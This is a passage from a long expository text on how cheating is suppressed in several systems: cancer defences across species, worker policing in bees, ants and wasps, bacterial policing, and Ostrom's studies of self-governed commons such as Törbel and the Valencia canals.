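where *C* is the number of stem cells at risk, *u* the mutation rate per division, *k* the number of divisions per year, *T* the number of years and *M* the number of mutations a cell needs. For bowel cancer, Nunney starts with an animal the size of a rock hyrax, a mammal weighing about 3 kg. He assumes four mutations, 73 divisions a year and a mutation rate of four in a million. The formula holds only for small risks. When it gives a number above 1, the result is best read as an expected number of cancers.

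| Animal | Weight | Reproductive lifespan | Expected bowel cancers if four mutations are enough | Extra mutations needed for a risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock hyrax | 3 kg | 11 years | 0.001 | none |
| Human | 59 kg | 55 years | 13 | 2.3 |
| African elephant | 3,940 kg | 65 years | 1,700 | 3.6 |

For the elephant, each additional mutation required for cancer reduces the risk by a factor of about 50. The 3.6 extra mutations correspond to about two more tumour-suppressor genes, since a cell has to lose both copies of each. The calculation uses reproductive lifespan because selection for cancer defences weakens once an animal stops reproducing. Aktipis (2015) similarly argues in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that the body suppresses cheating cells just strongly enough, and for long enough, to reach reproductive age.

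In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto noted that humans don't have vastly more cancer than mice, even though they have about 1,000 times as many cells and live 30 times as long. Many biologists came to describe this puzzle, known as Peto's paradox, as the absence of any link between body size and cancer across species. Researchers then began to find a link in larger surveys. In a survey of vertebrates published by Zachary Compton and colleagues in 2024, the risk of tumours, including benign ones, rose by 2.1% with each tenfold increase in body mass, according to the American Association for Cancer Research.

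Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed autopsy records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, found more malignant tumours in larger species and rejected the paradox. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that finding an increase doesn't resolve the paradox, because Peto's puzzle was about how small the increase is. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, reads Butler and colleagues' data as a rise in cancer risk from about 2.5% to 7% over a range of body mass that works out at roughly 3,000-fold. If every cell carried the same risk, an animal with 3,000 times as many cells as one with a 2.5% risk would be almost certain to get cancer.

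Butler and colleagues also think that large animals evolved better defences, so the two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Butler and colleagues report less cancer in birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly, and estimate that this history lowers the Asian elephant's cancer rate by 56%. Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) dispute this finding in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*. They argue that the statistical model mishandles differences in the number of autopsies, and they found no such association when they reanalysed the data. The measure of size change also doesn't distinguish lineages that shrank quickly from those that grew quickly. Lineages that shrank may have inherited strong defences from large ancestors, while those that grew may not yet have evolved defences to match their size.

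Some of the disagreement comes from limited data. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven datasets and found that larger mammals had slightly more malignant tumours but were slightly less likely to die of cancer. With fewer than 25 autopsies for a species, it is hard to distinguish a cancer rate of 10% from zero. The animals also lived in zoos, where diet and veterinary care differ from conditions in the wild. Dujon and colleagues conclude that the data can neither confirm nor reject the paradox, though they expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict. The evidence supports that expectation better than any precise estimate of how cancer varies with body size.

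### Extra copies of *TP53* in elephants

Elephants are the standard example of such defences. In *TP53 copy number expansion*, Sulak and colleagues (2016) counted 20 copies of *TP53* in the elephant genome and found that the number grew as elephants' ancestors became larger. Elephant cells also undergo apoptosis more readily than human cells after DNA damage. Sulak and colleagues found that the extra copies contribute to this response, and suggest that these copies helped elephants become large.

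Nunney doubts that selection spread the copies. Nineteen of the 20 are retrogenes, which arise when a cell turns a gene's RNA back into DNA, and they descend from one that was already broken. The full elephant protein is 390 amino acids long, but an early stop signal limited the ancestral retrogene's protein to 157, and 14 of the 19 now make 88 or fewer. The pattern fits chance duplication at a rate of about one per million generations. Nunney accepts that one or a few copies may have turned out to be useful, and *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* supports this narrower claim by identifying one retrogene that can trigger cell death. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of how well an elephant is protected from cancer.

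Besides killing damaged cells, a large animal can resist cancer by producing fewer of them. In *Insights into a long life without cancer*, Paniagua and Joyce (2026) attribute much of the bowhead whale's resistance to unusually good maintenance of its DNA.

### Competition between neighbouring cells

Neighbouring cells may still outcompete a cell that passes the internal checks. The lining of the human oesophagus gradually becomes a patchwork of mutant clones, each descended from one mutated cell. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports that clones favoured by selection cover less than 10% of the lining in people in their 20s and as much as 80% in those over 60. Most of these clones never become tumours.

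*Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours* (Colom and colleagues, 2021) describes one way early tumours are eliminated in mice. The researchers induced mutations with a chemical found in tobacco smoke and followed microscopic tumours in the oesophagus. Most of the tumours soon disappeared because neighbouring mutant clones displaced them. There was no sign that the tumour cells were dying or that the immune system was attacking them. More tumours disappeared when the researchers introduced highly competitive clones, and fewer did when they suppressed the competition with a drug. A commentary, *Cell competition*, notes that the surrounding tissue looked normal under the microscope but contained hundreds of small mutant clones per square millimetre.

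The same competition can restrain cells with defective p53. In *p53 mutation in normal esophagus promotes multiple stages of carcinogenesis*, such cells took over most of the oesophagus within a year in otherwise unmutated mice. They covered only 5.5% of the oesophagus in mice whose tissue already contained many other mutant cells.

In cell competition, cells that hold their place less well than their neighbours die or leave the tissue. A tumour can escape this by acquiring a mutation that makes it more competitive. *Cell competition and cancer from Drosophila to mammals* describes an argument that many tumour mutations mainly serve to hide a cell's weakness. Conditions in the rest of the body also affect which cells win. In fruit flies, high insulin levels turned one type of losing mutant into a winner, and the diabetes drug metformin suppressed the tumours that followed.

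This protection is partly accidental. The clones that displaced the mouse tumours were themselves mutants crowding out their neighbours, and a winning clone may be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Tissues can also push clumps of cancerous cells out of the sheet they are growing in, a process called apical extrusion. Extrusion fails when the cells break through the membrane beneath the sheet and invade the tissue below.

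### How tumours obtain blood and nutrients

Oxygen diffuses only a fraction of a millimetre through tissue, so a growing tumour soon needs new blood vessels. Healthy tissue also needs them when it grows or heals. Cells that run short of oxygen release vascular endothelial growth factor (VEGF), a protein that makes nearby vessels sprout towards them. Once the new vessels deliver enough oxygen, the cells release less VEGF and the sprouting stops.

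A tumour gets more blood from this system by growing. As its cells multiply, they run short of oxygen and release VEGF, which brings more blood and lets them multiply again. Some tumours also have mutations that keep VEGF production high when oxygen is plentiful. The system responds to an oxygen shortage whatever its cause, so it supplies a tumour as it would a wound. Tissues also produce proteins that inhibit vessel growth, and a tumour has to reduce these or release enough VEGF to overcome them. Vessels can grow densely into tumours even in simple animals, such as the earthworms with muscle tumours that Aktipis and colleagues describe.

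Cancer cells often waste nutrients too. Many take up large amounts of glucose and break it down only partly, which yields less energy per molecule than breaking it down fully and produces more acid. The acid damages another shared resource, the extracellular matrix, which is the network of proteins that holds tissue together. Tumours also release enzymes that dissolve the matrix, clearing a path into neighbouring tissue.

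VEGF is a shared resource within the tumour because it brings blood to all nearby cells, including those that don't make it. *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* (Salzet, 2026) describes how cells that don't produce VEGF can save energy and free ride on those that do. If free riders spread far enough, the blood supply fails for all the cells. Capp and colleagues note that free riders may drive the cooperative cancer cells to extinction. Many tumours still grow large, however, so the body can't depend on this tragedy of the commons as a defence.

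### Policing among bacteria

Bacteria in mixed groups don't all descend from a single founding cell and have no immune system, but some may police one another with poison. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases enzymes that digest protein outside the cell, and mutants that don't make these enzymes can still feed on the digested protein. The same genetic switch controls the enzymes, the production of cyanide and resistance to it, so a mutant that loses the switch stops contributing enzymes but also becomes vulnerable to its neighbours' cyanide. *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* reports that such mutants may still escape this punishment.

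Wechsler, Kümmerli and Dobay (2019), in *Understanding policing as a mechanism of cheater control in cooperating bacteria*, simulated individual cells of three types. Cooperators made a shared product, cheaters used it without contributing, and policers made both the product and a toxin that targeted cheaters. Policing did best when the toxin took few resources to make, was potent and long-lasting, and spread further than the shared product. But it broke down when mutations could stop a cell from making the toxin while leaving it resistant and still making the product. These mutants then spread as second-order free riders. A genetic link between the traits prevents this because a cell can't lose one without losing the others.

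### Immune surveillance and how cancers escape it

In vertebrates, specialised immune cells do much of the policing. Most cells display fragments of their own proteins on surface molecules called the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), or HLA in humans. T cells check these fragments and can kill a cell that displays an abnormal one, such as one from a mutated protein. T cells don't compete with skin or liver cells for a place in the next generation, so they gain nothing by letting a tumour grow.

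A cancer cell can escape by displaying less HLA, which hides the abnormal fragments. But natural killer cells, another type of immune cell, attack cells that display too little HLA. Cancer cells can also carry surface proteins that switch off the T cells that touch them. Salzet lists both reduced HLA and these proteins among the changes that disable policing from outside the cell. Immune attack favours such changes because it kills the recognisable cells and leaves the others to multiply. Some tumours also benefit from the immune response, since inflammation can promote their growth.

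Even a cancer that evades the immune system normally dies with its host, but the facial tumour of the Tasmanian devil, an Australian marsupial, outlives its hosts. Living tumour cells pass from one devil to another when the animals bite each other's faces while fighting or mating. The cells descend from a devil that died long ago, so their lineage has survived without ever entering an egg or sperm. Unlike an ordinary cancer, it can also carry adaptations evolved in one host into the next.

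A devil's immune system should reject another devil's tumour cells, as a human body rejects an unmatched transplant, but it often doesn't. Ågren and colleagues attribute this to low diversity in the devils' MHC genes, which makes one animal's cells look much like another's. That is probably only part of the explanation, because cells of the first such tumour biologists discovered also display very little MHC, leaving T cells with little to recognise. The disease threatens the species, but the devils seem to be evolving resistance.

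## How do insect colonies stop workers from breeding for themselves?

The workers in a honeybee colony are much less closely related than the cells of a body. A queen mates with about ten males, so relatedness among her worker daughters is only about 0.3. Workers can lay eggs, but fewer than one in a thousand does so while the queen is present, which is one of the best-studied results of policing in animals.

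Laying an egg takes little effort. A honeybee worker can lay about ten a day, so if a colony raises 50 males a day, five workers could supply all the eggs. Most of the effort goes into collecting food for the larvae. A worker that leaves an egg in the comb therefore claims food and care that other workers provide.

A worker that lays eggs usually stops contributing to the colony. In *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004) cite observations of queenless yellowjacket wasps in which laying workers never foraged, rarely fed larvae and spent much of their active time harassing other workers. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced only 50% to 75% as much as equal-sized colonies with a queen.

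In bees, ants and wasps, a fertilised egg becomes a female and an unfertilised egg becomes a male. Honeybee workers cannot mate, so their eggs almost always become males.

### Whose sons should a worker prefer?

Relatedness here means the chance that a relative has inherited the same copy of a gene picked at random from the worker. A worker passes on half her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Half of her genes came from the queen, and a brother has a one-in-two chance of carrying any one of those, so her relatedness to him is 0.25.

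Sisters are closer because a male has only one set of chromosomes and gives all of it to every daughter. Full sisters share all the genes they get from their father and on average half of those they get from their mother, so their relatedness is 0.75. Half-sisters share only the mother's part, so theirs is 0.25. A sister passes half her genes to her son, so a worker is half as related to a nephew as to his mother.

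| Males that mated with the queen | Average sister (*r*) | Average nephew | Brother | Worker's own son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Among the males in a colony, a worker is always most closely related to her own sons. But if the queen has mated more than twice, the worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Honeybee workers should therefore benefit from laying eggs themselves and from worker policing, which means destroying the eggs that other workers lay.

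However many times a queen has mated, she is more closely related to her own sons (0.5) than to her daughters' sons (0.25), so she gains by eating workers' eggs as long as doing so does her little harm. This behavior, called queen policing, is most common in small colonies, including those of bumblebees and paper wasps.

### How many workers would lay without policing?

Even without policing, some workers should refrain from laying eggs, because the colony would die if nobody fed the larvae. Suppose a large colony has *e* laying workers and *w* non-laying workers, and its output is proportional to *w*. If nobody removes workers' eggs, they far outnumber the queen's, and almost all males are workers' sons. Males then count for twice as much in the calculation, because a male's worker daughters can also pass on his genes, through their sons. A worker's relatedness to her own sons becomes 1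 and her relatedness to her nephews becomes *r*, while her relatedness to her sisters remains *r*.

If one more worker starts to lay, her sons replace about 1/*e* of the nephews, for a gain of (1 − *r*)/*e*. The colony also loses 1/*w* of its output of males and new queens, each worth *r* to her, for a loss of 2*r*/*w*. The two balance when the share of workers that lay is

*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

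This gives 14% for *r* = 0.75, 33% for *r* = 0.5 and 54% for *r* = 0.3. The expected share is higher in a queenless colony, which raises a last batch of males and no new queens. The loss is therefore only *r*/*w*, and the expected share becomes 1 − *r*.

| Species | *r* | Expected to lay with a queen but no policing | Observed with a queen | Expected to lay without a queen | Observed without a queen |
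|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.3 | 54% | 0.01–0.1% | 70% | 36–40% |
| Common wasp | 0.5 | 33% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 14% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

Kinship alone clearly can't explain why honeybee workers hold back from laying eggs when their colony has a queen. In their review *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that most of this restraint is enforced. They report that 40% of workers lay in queenless honeybee colonies and consider this close to a predicted 54%, but 54% is the prediction for a colony with a queen. The prediction for a queenless colony, 70%, is the better comparison. Queenless honeybee and common wasp workers both lay a good deal less than the model predicts. One possible reason is that the colony's output falls faster than the model assumes as more workers lay.

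The predicted 14% matches the figure for the paper wasp *P. chinensis* exactly, but this may be partly luck. The prediction assumes a large colony without policing, whereas *P. chinensis* queens eat up to 70% of workers' eggs.

### Eating the eggs

In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers treat worker-laid eggs differently from queen-laid ones. They chose honeybees because the queen mates many times, which made worker policing likely, and found that workers discriminated strongly against worker-laid male eggs. In experiments of this type, researchers use forceps to move eggs into test cells, mostly in unrelated colonies. Workers in these tests killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs, but also about 50% of queen-laid ones.

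Workers make far fewer mistakes with queen-laid eggs that nobody has moved, so policing is less wasteful than the earlier loss of half the eggs suggests. *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* reports that over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of queen-laid eggs from the cells where males develop and 4.1% from worker cells. Much of the earlier loss therefore probably came from the handling or the unfamiliar colony. The queen also refilled most emptied cells within three days.

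Wenseleers and Ratnieks, in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates or the queen killed workers' eggs more effectively. Ten species can't rule out other explanations, but they also compared queenless colonies, which have no policing. In those colonies, fewer workers laid eggs in species where workers were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in species where workers were more closely related. Kinship therefore restrains workers from laying, but effective policing can have a larger effect.

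### When does laying stop being worthwhile?

A worker whose egg is eaten can lay another, so egg-eating deters laying only if too few eggs survive to make up for the lost work. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) calculated the threshold in *When Resistance Is Useless*, assuming a honeybee colony of 35,000 workers in which the queen lays male eggs 25 times as fast as a laying worker.

Suppose a worker's egg is *S* times as likely to survive as a queen's egg. The first worker to lay replaces a fraction *S*/25 of her brothers with sons, and her relatedness to a son is 0.25 higher than to a brother. But because she stops working, the colony raises 1/35,000 fewer of her brothers (relatedness 0.25) and sisters (relatedness 0.3). The loss exceeds the gain when *S* is below about 0.16%, so policing has to remove more than 99.8% of workers' eggs for no worker to benefit from laying. In the European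 hornet, removing 97.7% is enough, because colonies have only about 400 workers and each idle worker is a larger part of the workforce.

Honeybee policing seems to fall short of the threshold at which workers would stop laying. Workers lay about 7% of male eggs but produce only 0.1% of adult males, which implies that about 99% of their eggs disappear. Even at 99% removal, the model predicts that about 47% of workers would lay. If thousands of workers laid, the 1% of their eggs that survived would outnumber the queen's male eggs.

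Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks attribute the honeybees' restraint to policing, and the difference between colonies with and without a queen supports this explanation. But if removing workers' eggs is only 99% effective, something else must also discourage laying. Workers sometimes attack nestmates whose ovaries are developing, which the model does not include. In the ant *Harpegnathos saltator*, such attacks can make a laying worker's ovaries shrink.

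### Controlling who becomes a queen

A female larva also has an incentive to become a queen, since she would then have her own offspring instead of helping to raise her sisters'. The same reasoning, with a relatedness of 1 to herself and 0.25 to the queen's sons, gives the expected share of female larvae that become queens as (1 − *r*)/1.25. This is 20% if the queen mated once and 56% if she mated ten times. Only about 0.01% of female honeybees actually become queens.

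Honeybee workers limit the number of queens by controlling how larvae are fed. They raise only the larvae in the few large queen cells on royal jelly, and larvae in the smaller worker cells get too little food to become queens.

*Melipona* bees, the stingless bees whose surplus queens cause a component tragedy, have no such control. Queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical closed cells, so a larva can become a queen without extra food. An estimated 5% to 20% do. The colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and workers soon kill the rest.

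Killing surplus *Melipona* queens doesn't remove a larva's incentive to become one. All *Melipona* queens come from the same kind of cell, so there is no separate group of legitimate queens for workers to spare. Even if workers kill nine in every ten, a larva that becomes a queen still has the same chance as any other queen of heading a colony. The killing also comes too late to recover the food that went into the surplus queen or the work she would have done as a worker. Honeybee workers that eat eggs also act after the fact, but they single out workers' eggs and destroy them before the colony has put much food or work into them. Controlling how much larvae are fed avoids even that small waste, but it works only if a queen needs more food than a worker and the workers can ration it.

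### Is policing about relatedness or efficiency?

The relatedness explanation of worker policing is that workers remove other workers' eggs to make room for closer relatives. The efficiency explanation is that unrestrained laying harms the whole colony, so workers benefit from stopping it whether they are more closely related to the queen's sons or to other workers' sons. Frank's general model of policing relies on the efficiency benefit, because policing in the model raises the group's output.

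Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, used genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps to find out whether males were the sons of queens or workers. If relatedness determines who produces males, workers should produce a larger share in species where they are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's. After accounting for the evolutionary links between species, Hammond and Keller found no significant association between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced. Workers were more closely related to other workers' sons in 43 of the species, but they produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of those.

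Comparisons within species also raised problems for the relatedness explanation. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only if the queen has mated several times, as the explanation predicts, but four ant species didn't fit this pattern. In three of the four, workers adjust the colony's ratio of males to females according to relatedness, so they can apparently detect relatedness but don't use it to decide whose sons to raise.

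Hammond and Keller concluded that the costs of worker reproduction account for most of the differences between species. A weakness of their sample is that only seven species were outside the group of 43, which left few cases where the relatedness explanation predicts policing.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied with a larger survey. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true. In a sample of 48 species, worker policing was also more common where relatedness favoured it. Both results held after the pair accounted for shared ancestry among species.

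The larger survey makes it hard to dismiss relatedness, but an average of 14% is still low for species in which workers would gain by raising each other's sons. European hornet queens usually mate only once, yet their workers still police. So do workers of the ant *Platythyrea punctata*, which are clones of one another and can't gain relatedness by favouring one egg over another. Policing can bring other benefits. Some policing workers lay their own eggs, and removing male eggs can shift the colony towards raising more females, which workers often prefer.

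Another proposal was that honeybee workers simply remove eggs that would never hatch. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject it because workers don't remove dead queen-laid eggs and queenless colonies raise many males from workers' eggs.

### An ant that polices only in large colonies

In *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, Moore and Liebig (2010) separated the effect of relatedness from other factors by studying colonies of different sizes. A colony of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* has one queen that mated once, so relatedness stays the same as the colony grows. Moore and Liebig put eggs from different sources into 15 colonies and counted the survivors after 24 hours.

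In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% of worker-laid eggs survived. Once colonies had more than 1,000 workers, no worker-laid eggs survived, while the median survival of their own queen's eggs was 100%. Relatedness can't explain this change. Neither can a simple efficiency account, which predicts the strictest policing in small colonies because losing one worker's labour hurts them most.

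Moore and Liebig offer two explanations for the lack of policing in small colonies, and both may be true. Egg-laying by workers may be so damaging in a small colony that workers have no reason to try it, which would make policing unnecessary. In unpublished observations, they saw no males and no workers with developed ovaries in young colonies. Workers in small colonies may also be unable to tell the queen's eggs from other workers' eggs. An established queen coats her eggs with particular hydrocarbons, but a young queen's eggs smell almost the same as a worker's, so a colony that destroyed unmarked eggs would destroy hers too. Workers from small colonies reliably recognised and attacked ants from other nests, so a poor sense of smell doesn't explain this.

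In later experiments, ants' ability to recognise workers' eggs depended partly on experience. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, separated groups of workers from their queens and gave some of them worker-laid eggs three times a week. At the start, 4% of worker-laid test eggs survived in these groups. After nine weeks, 76.7% did, compared with 24% in groups that had received queen-laid eggs and 17.9% in groups that had received none. Ants that had never met any eggs as adults rejected workers' eggs only if they had first lived with queen-laid eggs. Policing in this species may therefore weaken if workers lay eggs often enough for other workers to get used to them.

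### Dwarf queens and anarchistic bees

In several species of stingless bee that raise queens in large cells, some larvae in worker cells get around the food limit by becoming miniature queens. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, only about 0.6% of the females in worker cells do this, but worker cells are so numerous that these dwarf queens make up 86% of all queens reared. Workers kill most of them, and they make up only 22% of the queens that head colonies. A dwarf queen's chance of heading a colony is about 4.6% of a normal queen's.

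Small size also makes a dwarf queen less fertile. A female whose mother mated once is related by 0.5 to her own offspring and by 0.375 to a full sister's. If she would produce less than 75% as many offspring as a normal queen, she does better by remaining a worker and helping her sister. A miniature honeybee queen almost certainly could not lay enough eggs to maintain a colony of 35,000, which may be why honeybee larvae in worker cells never try to become queens.

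Some workers evade the policing of their eggs. In rare "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, workers lay many eggs that their nestmates leave alone, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble the queen's. A thesis by Châline (2004) includes a genetic analysis of one such colony, which arose naturally in Britain. In two Asian honeybee species, workers lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee queens eat workers' eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen.

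### The Cape honeybee clone

The Cape honeybee of southern South Africa is the exception to the rule that workers can lay only sons. More than 99% of a laying Cape worker's eggs develop into females without fertilisation, compared with less than 1% in other honeybees. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues, 2016) reports that Cape workers also have larger ovaries, and that those that lay as parasites give off queen-like scents and live for three to five months instead of about six weeks.

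The daughters of Cape honeybee workers are almost copies of their mothers, so policing brings no relatedness benefit. In a colony whose queen mated ten times, a worker's relatedness to another worker's daughter is 0.3 on average, the same as to a daughter of the queen. Cape workers still police one another and rarely breed while a queen is present, except when the colony is preparing to swarm. Workers are then the mothers of 40% to 60% of the young queens.

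The restraint fails when Cape honeybee workers enter colonies of the neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. The host workers fail to remove the intruders' eggs, perhaps because the eggs resemble a queen's. The eggs hatch into more parasites, which eat the colony's food and lay eggs of their own. The host queen disappears, and the colony eventually dies.

All the parasites in the neighbouring subspecies' range are a clone descended from one worker. The clone outlives the colonies it kills, as the Tasmanian devil's facial tumour outlives its hosts. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, report that invasions by these parasites have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990, and that the clone now occupies about 275,000 square kilometres.

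Host colonies have some defence because their workers attack and eject intruders. Neumann and Pirk introduced newly emerged bees into four host colonies, removed the survivors after ten days and repeated the test with new bees 36 hours later. An average of 19.7% of the clone's workers disappeared each day in the first trial and 39.4% in the second. The hosts also removed unrelated workers of their own subspecies, but more slowly, at 13.8% and 21.3% a day.

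Cape workers need about 6.5 days to become reproductively active. If the daily rates stayed constant, about 24% of the clone's workers would last that long in a colony that had not met them before, and about 4% in one that had.

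## How do communities stop overuse of shared pastures, water and fisheries?

Villagers who share a pasture are mostly too distantly related for kinship to keep them from overgrazing it, but unlike bees, they can meet, write rules and replace rules that fail. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compares mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. In each place the users had governed themselves for more than a century, and in the oldest case for roughly 1,000 years.

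Most Spanish farmers kept to the water rules, even though stolen water could save an entire crop in a dry season and the fine for stealing it was rarely more than a small fraction of what the water was worth.

### Cows and timber in Törbel

In Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, families own their fields and gardens, but their cattle spend the summer on a common alpine meadow. In 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the meadow, the forests and the wasteland. A newcomer who bought land in the village gained no right to any of these, because existing members decided whom to admit.

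In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule lets each citizen graze only as many cows on the shared pasture as he can feed through the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose research Ostrom relies on, found the village still enforcing it in the 1970s. A family can't get a larger quota by claiming to need one, because it must have the hay to feed the extra cows.

Checking the quota takes little extra work. Herdsmen look after all the cows together, and the village already counts each family's animals on arrival to determine how much cheese the family will receive. The official in charge can fine anyone who exceeds the quota, and he keeps half the fine.

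For timber, the village uses a lottery. A forester marks the trees that are ready to cut, and the eligible households work together to fell them, haul the logs and pile them into roughly equal stacks. Each household is then assigned a stack at random. A household gains nothing by making one stack bigger, because it doesn't know which stack it will get, much as a gene gains nothing by competing when meiosis is fair. Nobody may cut trees at any other time, so a villager who does is plainly breaking the rules.

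Ostrom found few reports of overgrazing on Swiss alpine meadows. Where it happened, either the limits on entry and herd size were too loose or several villages used one meadow without rules that covered them all.

### Taking turns at the canal in Valencia

Eighty-four farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met in 1435 to approve written rules for dividing the water. Many of the rules were already customary. The region gets little rain, and the flow of the River Turia varies greatly from year to year.

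When water is low, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer in turn opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he doesn't waste any. If he isn't ready when his turn comes, he has to wait for the next rotation. During a severe drought, officials decide how long each farmer may keep his gate open, based on the state of his crops.

When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, they can monitor each other with little effort. The farmer next in line has the most to lose if his neighbour runs over time, and he will notice because he is already waiting by the canal. The neighbour is there too, so he will notice if the next farmer opens his gate early.

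The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals. An elected official called the syndic, who must himself farm land on the canal, supervises the ditch-riders and can lose his job if he allocates water unfairly. Disputes go to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals hear the case without lawyers while other farmers look on, and they decide it immediately. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

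Surviving books of fines from the similar irrigation system of Castellón record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% of the offences involved taking water illegally, and most of the others involved harm such as flooding a road. The fines were a few pennies at most and depended on how serious the offence was and probably on what the offender could afford. The accuser received a third of the money and the syndic the rest. Two-thirds of the offenders appear only once in a year's records.

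Ostrom estimated that Castellón had about 1,000 irrigators, each with about 25 opportunities a year to steal water, or 25,000 opportunities in total. The books record about 200 thefts a year, which is 0.8% of those opportunities. She argues that the rate would still be low if the true number of thefts were four times as high. But nobody knows how many thefts the guards missed. If they caught only one in 20, farmers stole water at 16% of their opportunities.

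### Why a small fine can be enough

In the pool of ten described earlier, a penalty deters cheating only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. By that rule, a fine of a few pennies should have been too small to protect Castellón's water.

Ostrom's explanation draws on the political scientist Margaret Levi's account of why people pay taxes. Levi calls their behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance. People choose to pay as long as they think the money achieves its purpose and other people are paying too, but they also know that the state can force those who refuse. Enforcement therefore deters potential cheats and reassures people who comply that others are complying too.

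A farmer caught stealing water has to stop, pays a small fine and loses some of his reputation for reliability. He also learns that the guards would probably catch anyone else who tried it, which gives him a reason to trust the system. A heavy fine might leave a normally honest farmer resentful and less willing to cooperate. Penalties rise for repeat offenders and, in some communities, end in banishment.

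The same reasoning suggests why people bother to watch. Someone who intends to follow the rules only if others do needs to know whether they are. Ostrom explains how groups overcome second-order free riding by pointing to this need for information, along with the share of the fines and the respect that good guards receive. Her explanation is plausible, but her historical cases can't show how much each reward contributed.

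Japanese villages gave their guards considerable discretion. In some, "detectives" patrolled the common land on horseback in pairs and could demand cash or sake from a minor offender on the spot. The village also confiscated the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. One detective came upon 30 people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable plots before the official opening day. They thought the headman had set the date too late and that they would lose their crops. As a penalty, they had to donate to the village school.

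A commons can survive some rule-breaking. During the 1930s depression, nearly everyone in one Japanese village broke the rules, and witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. The villagers still limited what they stole, and the commons survived. During a drought in another village, Shiwa, a single breach in a dyke could have done enormous harm, so all the adult men patrolled every night, partly to watch one another and the regular guards.

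### Ostrom's eight principles

The rules in these places had little in common, so Ostrom looked for more general features that might explain why the systems lasted. She identified seven that all of them had and an eighth that the larger ones also had.

| Principle | What it requires | Effect on a would-be cheater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Outsiders can't help themselves, so members can expect to benefit from their own restraint |
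| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the resource, and users' duties in labour or money suit what they take | Taking a larger share brings larger duties |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | A member with a grievance can try to change a rule instead of breaking it |
| 4. Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to the users | Cheating is easier to detect, and a guard who ignores it can lose the post |
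| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its context | One lapse costs little, but repeated cheating becomes expensive |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | It is harder to exploit an ambiguous rule |
| 7. The right to organise | Governments don't challenge the users' right to make rules | A cheater can't escape a local rule by appealing to a higher authority |
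| 8. Nested organisation | Larger systems have rules at several levels | One group can't easily pass the costs of its overuse to another |

A rule that looks simple can still be ambiguous. Suppose every household must send one person for one day to clean the canal. The rule doesn't specify whether a ten-year-old counts as a person or four hours as a day. If some households send children and nobody objects, others will stop sending strong adults, and eventually the canal won't get cleaned.

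Some communities also align officials' interests with the group's. The Philippine irrigation societies give officials the use of land at the far end of the canal, where water arrives last, so the officials can water their own crops only if the farmers upstream leave enough.

Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and did not claim that all of them were necessary. She chose the cases behind it because they had lasted, so those cases alone couldn't show that communities that don't follow the principles fail.

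### Two fisheries without working limits

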